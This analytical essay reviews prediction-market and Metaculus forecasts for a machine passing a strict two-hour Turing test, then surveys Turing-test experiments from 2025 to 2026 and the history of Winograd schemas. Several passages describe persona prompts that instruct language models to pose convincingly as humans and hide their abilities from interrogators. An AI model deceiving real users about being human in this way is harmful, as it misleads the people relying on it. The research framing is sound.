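The first three are very demanding, but the pass mark is oddly lenient. With five foils, the machine needs only half the judges to rank it as more human than at least one foil. Judges who were guessing would rank it last of the six candidates one time in six, so it can pass even if judges rank it last three times as often as they would by chance. With a single foil, half the judges have to prefer the machine to the human, which is the usual 50% mark. An organiser can therefore make the test easier by adding foils.

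On 25 August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a pass was 10 March 2029. By 17 October it was 10 May 2029, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2026 to October 2033. The median had moved 61 days later in 53 days, so the expected pass came no closer. This probably means little, since the number of forecasters rose only from 174 to 175 and a few people revising their forecasts could account for the whole change. The median was still 10 May 2029 on 17 November 2025. These forecasts all predate the models released in 2026.

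### 85% for one test and a coin toss for another

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering Barnett's question gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet with Kapor, in which the interviews also last two hours. To compare this with the long test, one needs the chance that they gave the long test of being passed before 2030. On a straight line between the median and the 75% date, it is

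50% + 25% × (0.65 years / 4.4 years) ≈ 54%

A difference of about 30 percentage points is large for two tests of the same length, but their conditions explain some of it. The committee for the bet may choose laypeople as judges, whereas every judge in the long test must know how AI systems fail. A machine with a weakness that only specialists notice could pass the bet's test and fail the long one.

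The long test's pass mark, however, is easier for a perfect impostor to meet. Under the rough model used earlier for the bet, a perfect impostor would fail a single trial of the bet 44% of the time. It would fail the long test, with ten judges and five foils, less than 1% of the time. So the bet is easier than the long test for a machine with hidden flaws, but a machine without any is more likely to fail it by chance.

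There is also good reason to give the bet a higher probability than the long test, because its test is more likely to be held. The Long Now Foundation is supposed to hold a final session for the bet in 2029, while the long test will happen only if somebody volunteers to run it.

Part of the gap may come from how the two figures were calculated. The 85% is a median of individual probabilities, while the 54% comes from an average of curves. A minority of forecasters who are very doubtful about both tests could alone account for ten points or more of the gap.

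Inattention may also contribute. The question on the bet has attracted 525 forecasters, against 175 for the other question, but it opened in 2020 and many of them may not have looked at it recently. Metaculus counted 524 forecasters on 19 September 2025 and 525 on 9 November, with the probability at 85% both times.

For Kurzweil to win, the foundation has to hold a session, somebody has to enter a capable machine that will pose as a person, and the machine has to pass. If each of these has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.95³, or 86%. A forecast of 85% therefore leaves very little room for failure and looks too high.

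Traders on Manifold are much less confident about the same bet. One market, with 63 traders, was at 60% in a copy saved in July 2025. That November, a larger market was at 52%, and Manifold's version of the Metaculus question was at 55%. The larger market was at 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders, according to Accrue, a site that mirrors Manifold's markets. Everyone was forecasting the same event, so the wording can't explain this disagreement. Some traders seem to have thought harder about the procedure. One argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter" even if AI becomes intelligent enough.

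### Manifold's expected year

The headline number on *AGI When?*, Manifold's market on the year in which a capable machine will exist, is the mean of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities. It is therefore not comparable with a Metaculus median. One trader noticed that the headline was 2031 although the years 2025 to 2029 had 62% of the probability, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. A small chance of a very late date makes the mean several years later.

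The last option, 2049, also covers every later year, so someone who expects a pass in 2150 has to bet on 2049. The mean is therefore too early for that person, though it is still too late as an estimate of the typical case.

Copies of the market on mirror sites show a wide range of expected years:

| Copy stored | Total traded | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | Ṁ970,000 | 2031 |
| 18 May 2025 | Ṁ980,000 | 2034 |
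| 14 December 2025 | Ṁ650,000 | 2032 |
| 7 March 2026 | Ṁ1.1 million | 2036 |
| 7 March 2026 | Ṁ1.1 million | 2038 |
| 9 May 2026 | Ṁ1.1 million | 2046 |

The storage dates are too unreliable to show that traders became steadily more pessimistic. The copy of Manifold stored in December 2025 shows Ṁ650,000 traded, less than the one stored in April. Since the total traded can only go up, the December copy almost certainly shows an older price. The expected years in the two copies from 7 March 2026 differ by two, so at least one of those copies may also be out of date. When the copies are ordered by the amount traded, the expected year still rises, from the early 2030s to somewhere between 2036 and 2046.

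The figure of 2046 is hard to take seriously. If the market gave a probability of p to a pass by 2029, its expected year could be at most

2029p + 2049(1 − p)

This can reach 2046 only if p is at most 15%. Yet at about the same time, Manifold's traders gave Kurzweil a 54% chance of winning his bet by the end of 2029, and the rules of that bet are one of the standards proposed in *AGI When?*. With p at 54%, the expected year could be no later than 2038. Either one of the two prices is badly wrong, or the copies date from very different times.

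A thinly traded market can easily go wrong in this way. The expected year moved from 2034 to 2046 over roughly Ṁ120,000 of further trading. Manifold gives each newcomer Ṁ1,000, so that is about the combined starting balance of 120 new accounts. Some bets are also casual. One trader staked Ṁ23 on later dates because an advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had failed to show a use for generative AI.

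Other traders should correct such errors, but they earn little by doing so. Someone who thought in June 2026 that Kurzweil had an 85% chance of winning could buy shares at Ṁ0.54 and expect to make 57% by the end of 2029. That is about 14% a year, which is unattractive next to a market that pays out in a month. The wait can be far longer in *AGI When?*, where a trader who bets against the late years may have to hold the position until 2049. The trader can sell earlier, but only makes money if the price has moved in their favor by then. Metaculus has a similar problem, since its question on the long test doesn't close until 2100 and forecasters gain little by keeping their forecasts up to date.

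### Turing tests inside definitions of general AI

Two better-known Metaculus questions include a Turing test as one condition among several. One is about "weakly general" AI, and an older wording of it, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize
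- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten past exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

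*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Exam questions stay the same however good the machine gets, but a judge can look for whatever it still does badly. The test's difficulty depends on the judges, though, and the prize no longer exists to settle how hard it should be. The site's administrators interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges had given the chatbots Winograd schemas. Such a test is harder than a casual chat of the same length.

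The second question is about general AI rather than weakly general AI. Besides passing the two-hour test with images and audio, the system must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the first of these questions. Both median forecasts moved a good deal within a year (the middle half is in brackets where known):

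| Metaculus question | 30 October 2025 | 20 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| General AI | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Metaculus' forecast date for general AI moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026. The forecast for the long test may have moved too, in which case its median of May 2029 is out of date.

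A system must meet every condition to count as general AI, and the two-hour test is one of them. So if forecasters are consistent, those who put even odds on general AI by November 2030 must put at least even odds on a machine that can pass the test by then. Even odds on passing the test wouldn't imply even odds on general AI, because a system might pass the test easily but take longer to meet the model car condition.

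In the October figures from Metaculus, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI lay before 23 September 2026, a month in the past, although the question was still open. Old forecasts that nobody had revised probably explain some of this. But forecasting a past date can also be sensible, because the question resolves to the date when developers first publicly described the system, even if people only agree later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may think that a suitable system already exists. In a discussion of an earlier generation of models, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile.

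These medians have moved even more in the past. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a Metaculus question on general AI had a median of 2036 and an interquartile range of 2029 to 2059. The Decoder later reported that the date for the harder question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. New evidence should change a forecast, and language models improved a lot in this period. But a median that moves by 26 years in one year was not very reliable before the move, and may not be much more reliable now.

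Different crowds have also given different dates at the same time. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament that used similar conditions, including a two-hour adversarial test, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 2046 among experts. When the tournament ended on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus forecast for its own question on general AI was 2040, the earliest of the three dates for what was arguably the hardest set of conditions. The superforecasters had given only about a 5% chance of a pass before 2035. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, and their date looks the least accurate so far.

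### A machine that people can still spot

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, also used an adversarial Turing test to define AGI in its January 2023 forecast (Samotsvety, 2023). Under this definition, AGI arrives when somebody develops a system that can pass the test against a human who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than a third of the foils. Eight members' probabilities of AGI averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a median of 2038 and a mean of 2041, which was raised by two late answers.

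The members added that a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would greatly change the 2030 figure. They also noted that their record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, so it is limited evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

The group also recognised a problem with its definition, because people might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. One member, Sempere (2023), had made this argument a few days earlier in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*. The title refers to the film *Blade Runner*, in which investigators identify androids by asking about particular emotions and memories. Sempere thought people would probably keep finding ways to identify machines as the machines improved. His examples for images included watermarks, a bias towards a certain kind of prettiness, and trouble with details such as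 hands, teeth and lettering.

Some of these examples are failures of ability, while others are choices made by a company. General progress tends to remove failures such as malformed hands, but a watermark will stay until the company decides to remove it. Several giveaways in text are also company choices. As a trader on Manifold pointed out, a system trained to be consistently truthful or never vulgar would be easy to detect however intelligent it was. A judge could also ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon. A person would probably say they had no idea, while a commercial model might explain why it couldn't help.

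A machine could do most office work and still fail a strict test every time. A reader of Samotsvety's forecast suggested that a machine might also pass the test but have little effect on the economy, because of regulation or because it costs more than the workers it would replace. The test date is therefore a poor proxy for the date when AI transforms the economy, which could come earlier or later.

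Samotsvety's solution was to tell its members to interpret the definition "in spirit". This was reasonable for a group interested in AGI, but it means the 31% is not really a forecast of a Turing test. If Sempere is right that detection will long remain possible, a member who took the definition literally should have given a lower probability.

### Who would hold the test

Samotsvety's forecast and Manifold's *AGI When?* are about what machines can do, while the Metaculus question on the long test resolves only when someone publishes a credible document showing that a machine passed.

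If somebody holds a strict test every four years on average, at times unrelated to progress in AI, the average wait between a machine becoming able to pass and the next test is four years, and the median is almost three. Someone who took the conditions literally and expected a documented pass in May 2029 would have to expect a machine to be able to pass by about the summer of 2026. Some forecasters may have believed that in 2025, but it seems more likely that many were thinking about ability and ignoring the wait.

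A strict test would cost $44,000, which a university could cover with a grant. If ten judges each interview a machine and five foils for two hours each, the judges work 120 hours and the foils work 100, all paid at an expert rate of $200 an hour.

AI companies may not want their models to pass, because a pass would publicise that their product can deceive specialists for two hours. One Manifold user doubted that building such a deceptive AI would be smart. A company also couldn't easily run the test itself, because Metaculus' administrators try to exclude tests with conflicts of interest. A university group like Jones and Bergen's is better placed to organise it, since it already has the method and would mainly need longer sessions, expert participants and a model whose maker allows it to pose as a human.

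If nobody holds a test, the outcome of a forecasting question about it depends on the question's detailed rules. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened that September, two years after the last contest, when the medal was no longer on offer. It resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month later. Five people had forecast by then, and Metaculus gives their median as July 2031.

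In August 2025 forecasters gave a 1.3% chance that a documented pass of the long test would come after 2100 or never. This seems too low, because people may lose interest in the test once machines are plainly more capable than they are, and the question would then stay open.

The general AI question could resolve without a two-hour interview, because a "confident credible statement" by the developers or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts is enough. The bet could also end without one if Kapor or Kurzweil concedes, which one Manifold trader considers the best chance any of these markets has of being settled.

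## Experiments with language models, 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a two-hour test with expert interrogators, so the best evidence of how close machines are to passing one comes from shorter experiments. Two of these had opposite results. In one run from San Diego, interrogators picked a language model over a real person in 73% of five-minute games. In the other, at a University of Canterbury laboratory in New Zealand, interrogators did so in one game out of 37. Both teams used the three-party test with ordinary people as interrogators, so something else must explain the difference.

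### Two chat windows and five minutes

Jones and Bergen released their preprint in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in May 2026 with another experiment. For the first two experiments, they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human foil.

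Each interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a foil and one with a machine, and wrote the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. After five minutes, or earlier if they had decided, interrogators chose the partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They did not learn whether they were right.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with the rules of the game, a description of the screen, news from after their training, and local facts such as the students' current courses. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who uses slang.

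| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with paid workers | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

The 1,023 games give fairly precise results for the main machines. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona at most once, so its 254 verdicts come from 254 different people, and a few unusually gullible interrogators can't have produced the 73%. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models in an exploratory study and then tested them in new games, so the reported results aren't just the luckiest from that earlier search.

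LLaMA's result with students is less convincing. It won 49 of 108 games, which is not significantly below 50%, but its true rate could be as low as 36%. This standard can be lenient. With paid workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games and LLaMA without it won 33 of 70, yet neither rate was significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen don't count these as robust passes because, without the persona, both models clearly failed with the students.

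### What the persona changed

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMA's by 18, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Jones and Bergen assigned machines to interrogators at random, so these differences are good evidence that the persona itself improved the results. The persona's effect on GPT-4.5 was also larger than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without a persona, which was about 15 points.

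Without the persona, neither OpenAI model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Their fluency helped little because interrogators already expected a machine to be fluent. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, and another took its sarcasm for a human trait.

Jones and Bergen deny that the persona undermines the pass. They argue that a language model without any instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Somebody also wrote the instructions that produced ELIZA's behaviour, and a company could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. These points are fair if the question is whether a machine can pass. But the models already had instructions to seem human, and they couldn't work out how until somebody told them. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human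 than real humans*, Jones calls the prompting relatively easy.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each partner with their own ideas of people and machines, and that GPT-4.5's persona fitted their ideas of people and contradicted their ideas of machines. The human participants had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like a slangy nineteen-year-old.

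### Small talk and strange remarks

Interrogators made small talk, and in half the games they also asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19% of games they asked directly whether the partner was human, and in 13% they tested whether the partner knew about things like the weather or the game's screen. Strange remarks and jailbreaks worked best, and questions about the weather and human experiences worked worst. A language model is trained on a lot of writing about falling in love, so it can describe the feeling without having had it.

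Interrogators most often based their verdicts on style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were right more often when they noticed how a partner handled questions, such as whether the partner always asked one back.

Students did better than paid workers against all six machines. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, whereas paid workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the partner to say something taboo. But with one exception, students were also more accurate when both groups used the same approach, so their questions don't explain much of the difference. Shared knowledge of the campus may explain more of it.

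### Tripling the time limit

The third experiment extended the games to fifteen minutes, and interrogators could no longer stop early. The 205 participants came from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games, the win rates were 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMA and 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5 and LLaMA were both above the 50% mark, though GPT-5's lead over the human foils was only marginally significant.

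Jones and Bergen conclude that their earlier result was not an artefact of time pressure. They are right about the pass, but the longer games seem to have helped interrogators. Only LLaMA and ELIZA played under both time limits. With paid workers, LLaMA fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either fall alone could be due to chance, but their average, weighted towards the more precise figure, is about 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

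The extra time may not have caused all of that. The participants were different people and had probably had several more months to get used to chatbots. GPT-5's result is even harder to compare with GPT-4.5's 76%, because both the model and the time limit changed, and Jones and Bergen had picked the persona for its success with other models.

In the five-minute games, interrogators facing LLaMA were more accurate when their games lasted longer, but those facing ELIZA were less accurate. The ELIZA result makes sense if people who recognised ELIZA stopped early and only the confused ones continued.

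### One win in 37 games

To follow Turing's instructions more closely, Temtsin and colleagues brought participants into a laboratory, used interrogators without expertise in AI and set no time limit. In 37 games, GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played against a human. In another 37, a man pretending to be a woman played against a woman, as in Turing's original party game.

Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of its 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. Guessing would do that well about once in 3.6 billion sets of 37 games. The machine's win rate was 3%, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 14%. In the man-woman game, interrogators were right 43% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing.

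The man-woman game is a useful control because the men's success at Canterbury shows that a good imitator could win there. GPT-4-Turbo's failure therefore wasn't caused by a procedure that makes imitation impossible. ELIZA was a control for the opposite problem in San Diego, where its losses showed that interrogators could catch a poor imitator.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Restrepo Echavarria, 2025) reports ten games with ChatGPT-4, in which interrogators identified the machine nine times. They tended to explain that it answered more intelligently than the human. A persona prompt would include an instruction to hide such abilities.

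Giunti (2025), in a reply also called *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails and the claim that nobody had run a minimally serious test before. He objects that the criteria are rigid and the data limited. The data are limited, but nine identifications in ten games are enough to show that this machine, used in this way, did worse than chance.

### Five questions in half an hour or more

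*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a test run in Finland in May 2026, also with no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and because spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish.

Each of the 36 participants who finished was an interrogator in one game and the human foil in another at the same time. An interrogator typed a question, the foil and the machine both answered, and the two answers appeared together. The interrogator then chose the more human one and explained why. After at least three questions came a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen score the verdicts with an *identification ratio*:

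(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The score is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, so it is 1 if everybody is right and 0 at chance. The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, which gives a score of 1/36, or about 0.03.

The machine met the pass mark that Segersven and Henttonen had preregistered, which was a ratio not significantly different from zero. That mark is easy to meet with 36 games, because the machine would still have passed if interrogators had identified it in 23 games and failed to in the other 13.

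The Finnish games also contained little conversation for their length. Interrogators asked about five questions on average, and no one asked more than 13. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages per conversation, roughly eleven of them from the interrogator. In number of messages, the Finnish games were closer to the five-minute games, which had eight. Players presumably spent much of the time waiting for other people, since everyone was playing two roles.

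The format also gave the machine some help. Because both answers appeared together, nobody could notice that one partner typed implausibly fast. The program also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which it wouldn't have before replying in an ordinary chat, and instructed it to match that length. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the machine, but they consider it a way to keep length from giving the machine away.

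ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the persona itself after Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question and avoids lists. So this model could produce a workable persona when asked for one, whereas the models tested in San Diego had not found one on their own when told to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen did not test ChatGPT 5.2 without the prompt, so it is unclear how much the prompt mattered.

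The interrogators' explanations show why many of them were wrong. In 23 of the 178 rounds, interrogators cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One interrogator asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The human suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen, and the machine said not to worry so much about what others think. The interrogator took the machine for the human because it had left out a comma and used a casual verb form.

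This weakens Jones and Bergen's argument that a model has to seem more human than half of its human rivals to succeed in a three-party test, and so can't succeed through superficial tricks alone. If interrogators treat slang as proof of humanity, a machine can win just by using more slang than its human rival. Interrogators in Finland did worst when they judged by language style, with an identification ratio of −0.35. They did better when they looked for memories and tastes (0.14) or for known weaknesses of language models (0.29).

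### Prompt, model, time and people

The persona is the best-supported explanation for why GPT-4.5 passed and GPT-4-Turbo didn't. Jones and Bergen varied the persona while keeping the model, interrogators and time limit the same, and GPT-4.5's win rate rose from well below 50% to well above it. Temtsin and colleagues first reported their experiment in January 2025, before Jones and Bergen published this persona.

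Earlier two-party games also show how much the prompt matters. In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed as human in 6% of games with one prompt and 50% with another. The 6% comes from only 18 games, but the true rate for that prompt is very unlikely to be above 30%.

In the same experiment, the older GPT-3.5 scored only 14% with the prompt that gave GPT-4 its 50%. A good prompt is therefore not enough, since the model also has to be able to keep up the impersonation. GPT-4 apparently could, at least for five minutes. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time in two-party games. The newer GPT-4o reached 77% with a persona in the same study.

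These results make it unlikely that GPT-4-Turbo failed only because it was old. GPT-4, a closely related model, did far better with a persona, though in an easier version of the test. Without a persona, GPT-4o won only 21% of its three-party games, so a somewhat newer model without one would probably have failed at Canterbury too.

One can go from the best San Diego result towards the Canterbury result by changing one thing at a time, until the last step, which changes the model, the setting, the time limit and the interrogators together:

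| Condition | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, all interrogators | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |
| GPT-4o without persona, students only | 17% |
| GPT-4-Turbo at Canterbury | 3% |

The first step, removing the persona, is enough to turn a pass into a failure. Most of the drop in percentage points has occurred by the time only students are counted, but the last step, from GPT-4o to GPT-4-Turbo, is large in terms of odds. Against students, GPT-4o won one game for every five it lost, and GPT-4-Turbo won one for every 36. That is a sevenfold change in odds, compared with about fivefold from removing GPT-4.5's persona. The sevenfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single win. Luck alone would produce a gap this large in that direction about 3% of the time.

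The order of the steps also affects how much each one seems to matter. If GPT-4o had kept a persona, as in the two-party games, replacing GPT-4.5 with it might have made the result only slightly worse. The table can't separate the model's effect from the prompt's, because a persona helps some models more than others.

It is harder to say why GPT-4-Turbo failed so thoroughly. The time limit probably isn't the main reason, since Canterbury's interrogators took about 14 minutes on average and GPT-5 won most of its 15-minute games. Canterbury's interrogators had no fixed limit and could continue until they felt sure. Interrogators in Finland could too, and they still did no better than chance, though they asked few questions.

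The interrogators may account for some of the difference. Neither team recruited AI experts, so expertise can't explain it, but the choice of laypeople matters. Students and paid workers in San Diego differed by 19 points against LLaMA with the same persona. People who share a background can ask about things an outsider wouldn't know. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

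A laboratory may also make people more careful. With a researcher nearby, both the interrogator and the foil have less opportunity to look at another browser tab. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments compared a laboratory test with an online one while keeping everything else the same, so the effect could be twenty points or zero.

The choice of benchmark does not explain why GPT-4-Turbo failed and GPT-4.5 passed. Giunti distinguishes absolute criteria, such as a 50% win rate, from relative ones, which compare the machine's score with a human's. A machine can pass one and fail the other. In one experiment, people took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, which is above 50% but below the real humans' score. In the Canterbury man-woman game, interrogators were wrong 57% of the time, so a machine would have to fool them that often to match the men. GPT-4-Turbo's 3% fails by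 both criteria, and GPT-4.5's 73% passes by both if the 57% would also hold for Jones and Bergen's interrogators. Only results like LLaMA's 56% and GPT-5's 59% are close enough for the choice to matter.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this by repeating the Canterbury procedure with an old and a new model, each with and without a persona. Playing 37 games for each of the four combinations would take 148 games, or about 35 hours of conversation. If GPT-4-Turbo still lost almost every game with a good persona, the likely cause would be the setting or the interrogators.

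### How far this is from two hours

None of these experiments is close to a two-hour test with determined experts.

| Experiment | Length of a game | Interrogators | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two experiments | Up to 5 minutes | Students and paid workers | 73% (GPT-4.5) |
| Jones and Bergen, third experiment | 15 minutes | Paid workers | 59% (GPT-5) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | No expertise in AI | 3% (GPT-4-Turbo) |
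| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes for about five questions | Finnish adults | 44%, with 8% undecided (ChatGPT 5.2) |

At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a two-hour conversation would have about 176 messages, compared with the 22 in GPT-5's and LLaMA's conversations. The machine would have more to remember and more chances to contradict itself. Its character may also become less convincing. A machine playing an introverted nineteen-year-old can give short answers for five minutes without arousing suspicion, but a person who had agreed to spend two hours proving they were human would normally try harder.

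Tripling the length of the test from five to fifteen minutes seems to have lowered a machine's score by 10 points. Two hours is almost two further triplings. If each tripling has the same effect, a very rough estimate is that GPT-5 would fall from 59% to about 40%, and LLaMA from 56% to about 37%. Both would fail a 50% mark, though not nearly as badly as GPT-4-Turbo did. The margin of error on the 10-point drop grows to about 16 points over two triplings, and the decline may not continue at the same rate. Interrogators may run out of ideas after half an hour, or they may become much better once they have a long record of claims to check.

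The estimate also assumes the same kind of interrogator. Jones and Bergen's interrogators rarely tried the most successful approaches, and in Finland only 14% of rounds relied on known weaknesses of language models. Experts told to expose the machine would presumably use such methods all the time, so they should catch it more often than these laypeople did. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Jones and Bergen's preprint argued against saying that AI has passed the Turing test until it passes under stricter conditions.

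Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, made the test harder without making it much longer by having a language model imitate one of the paper's authors to 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. The system could search ten years of the author's messages. In games of up to ten minutes, the judges picked the real author over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, a 35% win rate for the machine. When the machine competed with another friend imitating the author, the judges chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

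This is impressive because a friend knows how the author writes and what he or she would find funny. But the rules made the impostor harder to detect. Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The experimenters had introduced topics partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which an adversarial interrogator would ask. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related experiment in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. Current methods fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances.

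Machines are further behind in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best speech system human 38% of the time in English and 37% in Chinese, compared with 87% and 70% for real people. A test with audio would therefore be harder to pass than Jones and Bergen's.

Jones and Bergen recommend tests of an hour or several hours, experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, rewards for good performance, and practice with feedback. Practice might make a large difference, even within an afternoon. An interrogator who learns after each game that the casual writer was the machine would probably stop treating slang as a sign of a human after a few rounds. In the 2023 games, the weaker GPT-4 prompts tended to do better against first-time players, which suggests that players learned to recognise them.

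## Language, common sense and perception: which advances were needed

Long before language models could pass for people, researchers argued about which abilities a machine would need to do so. Some thought it needed common sense about the physical and social world. Others thought it needed the unconscious associations people acquire growing up human, or senses and a body. A long conversation also requires other abilities, such as remembering what one claimed an hour ago. Researchers have tested most of these abilities, and machines have often done better than critics expected, though sometimes for unimpressive reasons.

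### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with a multiple-choice exam about pronouns. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." If you ask people what is too large, they answer "the trophy", usually without noticing that "it" could also mean the suitcase. If you change "large" to "small", they answer "the suitcase". The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know how objects fit into containers to choose the right answer.

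Levesque called such pairs *Winograd schemas*, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why these schemas are hard to write. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car that overtook a school bus because "it" was going fast is also too easy, since a program could guess the answer from how often racing cars and speed appear together in text. Davis wrote most of the original collection himself, at about three pairs an hour, and the standard version has only 285 sentences.

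Simple rules of thumb do no better than chance on these pairs. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun would give the same answer to both sentences, and that answer is right for only one of them, so its expected score is 50%. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences. People score around 95%.

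Levesque thought his exam was easier to mark than a Turing test and harder to cheat on. Loebner Prize winners relied on jokes and changes of subject, which don't help a program that has to choose between "trophy" and "suitcase".

The only Winograd schema contest was held at an AI conference in 2016, and it ended before the round that would have used Winograd schemas. The first round used 60 pronoun problems from published texts, which are easier to collect than schemas. In one problem of this type, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel "while she dressed the little baby", and the reader has to work out who "she" is. Six systems entered, and the best answered 35 of the 60 problems correctly (58%). If every problem had two possible answers, a program that guessed would do at least that well about 12% of the time, and the best of six such programs would do so more than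 half the time. Most of the other contestants had written facts into their programs by hand, but only those needed for the published examples.

Three years later, language models had more or less solved the problem. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original collection, 57.1%, to 2018. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group's reached 90.1% that November. Kocijan was a graduate student at the time, and in 2011 the AI researcher Ed Hovy had told one of the challenge's designers that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. The successful systems learned from large amounts of ordinary text, without anyone having to write down common-sense facts for them, and most were then trained on similar pronoun problems.

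It is unclear whether the models had acquired common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the challenge, concede that it was a poor measure of common sense, let alone intelligence. They cite Elazar and colleagues, who blame the high scores on lenient marking, clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly.

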